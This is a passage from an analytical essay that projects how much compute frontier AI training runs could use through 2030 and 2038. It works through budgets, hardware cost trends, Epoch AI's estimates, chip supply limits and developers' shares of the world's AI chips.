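| $1.4 trillion (10×) | 2× | 6.2 × 10³⁰ (1.62×) | 2.9 × 10³¹ (1.89×) | 5.8 × 10³¹ (2.02×) |

At Abilene's cost, every FLOP figure would be about a third lower and the growth rates would not change.

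If training compute kept growing at the recent pace of 5× a year from 2028 to 2038, it would reach 5 × 10³⁵ FLOP, more than 8,000 times the highest figure in the table. Even with a tenfold budget, the fastest hardware growth and the margin saving, compute only doubles each year. At the recent pace, that decade of growth would take about four and a half years. With a flat budget and hardware improving 1.4× a year, the decade's growth would take about two years at the recent pace.

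The larger budgets are demanding but not extreme by forecasters' standards. Tripling a budget over ten years requires growth of 12% a year, and increasing it tenfold requires 26%. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that after 2030, as power and chips ran short, spending on the largest cluster would grow 20% a year in its median scenario and 30% in its aggressive one. Over ten years, those rates would multiply a budget by about 6 and 14.

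Budgets and hardware matter about equally over this decade. Raising the budget tenfold multiplies the training compute by 10, and raising hardware growth from 1.2× to 1.5× a year multiplies it by 9.3. The margin saving only doubles it. After 2038, hardware would matter more if budgets had reached a ceiling. Over twenty years, growth of 1.5× a year would give 87 times as much compute as growth of 1.2×.

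Adding the margin saving to a fast hardware trend may count the same gain twice. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, one commenter also expected performance per dollar to grow 1.4× a year until 2045. He combined yearly growth of 1.25× in computing per square millimetre with about 1.1× in chip area per dollar, and the second figure included a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin shrank. Nesov replied that the margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre. At that share, removing the margin would buy only 1.33 times as much compute.

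Longer training runs could add more compute than lower margins would, because extending runs to 8.6 months would give a one-time 2.5-fold increase in every figure in the table.

### If a new method made the whole system ten times cheaper

Cutting the total cost of a system tenfold would buy as much extra compute as raising the budget tenfold. With that cut, and hardware otherwise improving 1.4× a year, $140 billion would buy 1.4 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2038, and compute would have grown 1.76× a year. If the budget also rose tenfold and hardware improved 1.5× a year, it would buy 2.9 × 10³² FLOP. Compute would then have grown 2.4× a year, still less than half the recent rate.

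A new way to make chips could not make compute ten times cheaper by itself, because even if AI chips were free, a budget would buy less than twice as much compute. Networking, buildings and power equipment would also have to become ten times cheaper.

The yearly cost would also fall less than the purchase price. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, of which $0.9 billion is running costs. Cutting the other $7.6 billion to a tenth would lower the total to about $1.7 billion, a fifth of the original.

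### Epoch AI's projections for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could technically be by 2030, considering four limits on its size. It left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
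| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between steps of the calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible and that power would become scarce first. That much compute is four times the reference for 2028 and twice what Nesov's flat budget would buy in 2030.

The difference comes from how developers would use the machine. Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW for 72 days. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times the compute but only about 200 times the power, or 6 GW, because Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and the run to last three times as long, about seven months.

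Nesov assumes 16-bit arithmetic and half that run length, so the same machine does a quarter as much training. That is 5 × 10²⁸ instead of 2 × 10²⁹, which exactly matches the reference. Epoch AI's 2030 run therefore needs a machine about the size Nesov projects for 2028. In 2030, that machine would cost roughly $70 billion at Nesov's prices or $110 billion at Abilene's. A flat budget of $140 billion would be more than enough if developers train for seven months in 8-bit arithmetic.

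Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, makes a more ambitious projection, extending existing trends unless there is a clear reason for them to stop. Training compute would keep growing 4× to 5× a year, and the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much as those of 2025, or 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with Grok 4 as the baseline. The cluster to train such a model would cost about $200 billion.

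These numbers also fit the reference if the run is longer and uses lower-precision arithmetic. At Nesov's prices, $200 billion in 2030 buys a system capable of 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in his standard run. Training for seven months in 8-bit precision would raise that to almost 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At Abilene's cost, the same seven-month run would reach slightly less than 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

AI developers' revenue has so far grown faster than *AI in 2030* assumed, while training compute seems to have grown more slowly. The report projected that revenue would triple each year, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. If training compute had grown 4× to 5× in the year after Grok 4, a leading run would use 2 × 10²⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a leading model of 2026. This is only a hint that growth has slowed, because it rests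 on a single outside estimate and the model's developer has not published the figure.

Epoch AI's other projection from 2025 put the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 at $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion, depending on the scenario. These figures count computing and network hardware but not buildings. The lowest scenario assumed that developers would finish the clusters already under construction and then stop growing. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost about $47 billion, including roughly $30 billion for computing and network hardware. The low scenario for 2030 already looks too low, although SpaceX shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor and does not devote all of it to one training run.

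In 2026, Epoch AI revisited how fast developers can obtain compute, but it did not give a new figure for the largest training run in 2030. It argued in May that the leading developers could quadruple their compute each year for only a few more years, after which growth would depend on the world's total supply of AI chips. It did not expect growth to stop abruptly, because even flat capital spending keeps adding chips to those already running.

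This slowdown could be gradual. Suppose the computing capacity added each year has been growing 2.6× a year, but capex then stays flat and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much capacity as the year before. If no chips retire, total capacity still grows 1.9× in the first year, 1.65× in the second and 1.55× in the third, slowly approaching 1.4×.

Nesov describes a similar sequence in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026), but he expects chip supply rather than budgets to determine the pace. He thinks exponential growth will end by about 2028, when EUV machines and skilled workers run short. Growth would slow again from around 2032, as old chips being retired began to offset new ones. He argues that newer processes need more EUV exposures per wafer, so new computing capacity may grow little faster than the number of machines. On Patel's figures, that number would grow only about 14% a year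 after 2030, below the slowest hardware rate in the table.

A commenter objected that TSMC would learn from its current shortage of factory space and that Google and Chinese companies could add supply. Nesov rightly answered that more factory space would not help if scanners were the limit. But his argument assumes that chip designers will get little more computing from each exposure, and they have often found ways to get more.

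### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A developer can also train a larger model by moving existing chips from other work. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing the five largest developers used at the end of 2025. The table compares these estimates with the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation then. That range allows for a delay of three to six months between a chip's sale and its first use.

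| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of the world's working AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6–8% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38–51% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI account for the often-quoted 20% to 30%. The figures for Google and Meta are less certain, because both companies also use their chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents many out. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

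A single training run uses far less. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it lasts. The share is similar for Colossus 1, the data centre where xAI trained its models in 2025. It had about 200,000 H100-equivalents that February, according to Epoch AI. That was 2% of the world's stock at the time, which AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of AI scenarios, put at about 10 million.

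The rest of a developer's chips serve customers or run experiments, which at OpenAI take far more computing than final training runs.

In its 2024 projection, Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company might hold 33% of AI data centre capacity in 2030 and devote 80% of that to a large run when the run began. That run would use 26% of the world's capacity, about ten times today's 2.5%. OpenAI could raise the share fourfold, to about 10%, by using 80% of its chips for one run. The remaining factor of 2.6 would require outbidding other users of AI chips.

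The rising share of chips used for the biggest training run has been an important source of growth in its compute. One of Nesov's commenters split the growth he expected over three years into better chips (1.35× a year), more chips (1.65×) and a larger share of them for the biggest run (1.5×). Together these give about 3.3× a year, which falls to 2.2× when the share stops rising. At 1.5× a year, the share would grow tenfold in less than six years.

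The leading companies could run out of room to grow sooner. Epoch AI gives an example in which two developers together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

Moving a larger share of chips to training gives a one-time gain that ends well before the share reaches 100%, because a developer still needs chips to serve the customers who pay for them. A tenfold increase in the share would raise training compute as much as about 17 months of growth at the recent rate of 5× a year.

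Reallocation also overlaps with the budgets in the scenario table, because those budgets are the purchase price of the whole system, whether the developer bought it for the run or already had it for other work. If the world's stock grows 2.25× to 2.6× a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it will reach 230 to 350 million at the end of 2028. The reference system would then be 4% to 7% of the total, already more than today's 2.5%. Raising that share to 26% would multiply compute by another four to six. The chips for that run would have cost $560 billion to $840 billion, which is between the threefold and tenfold budgets. A developer could therefore reach that scale without buying a new system, but it would give up what those chips would otherwise have earned during the run.
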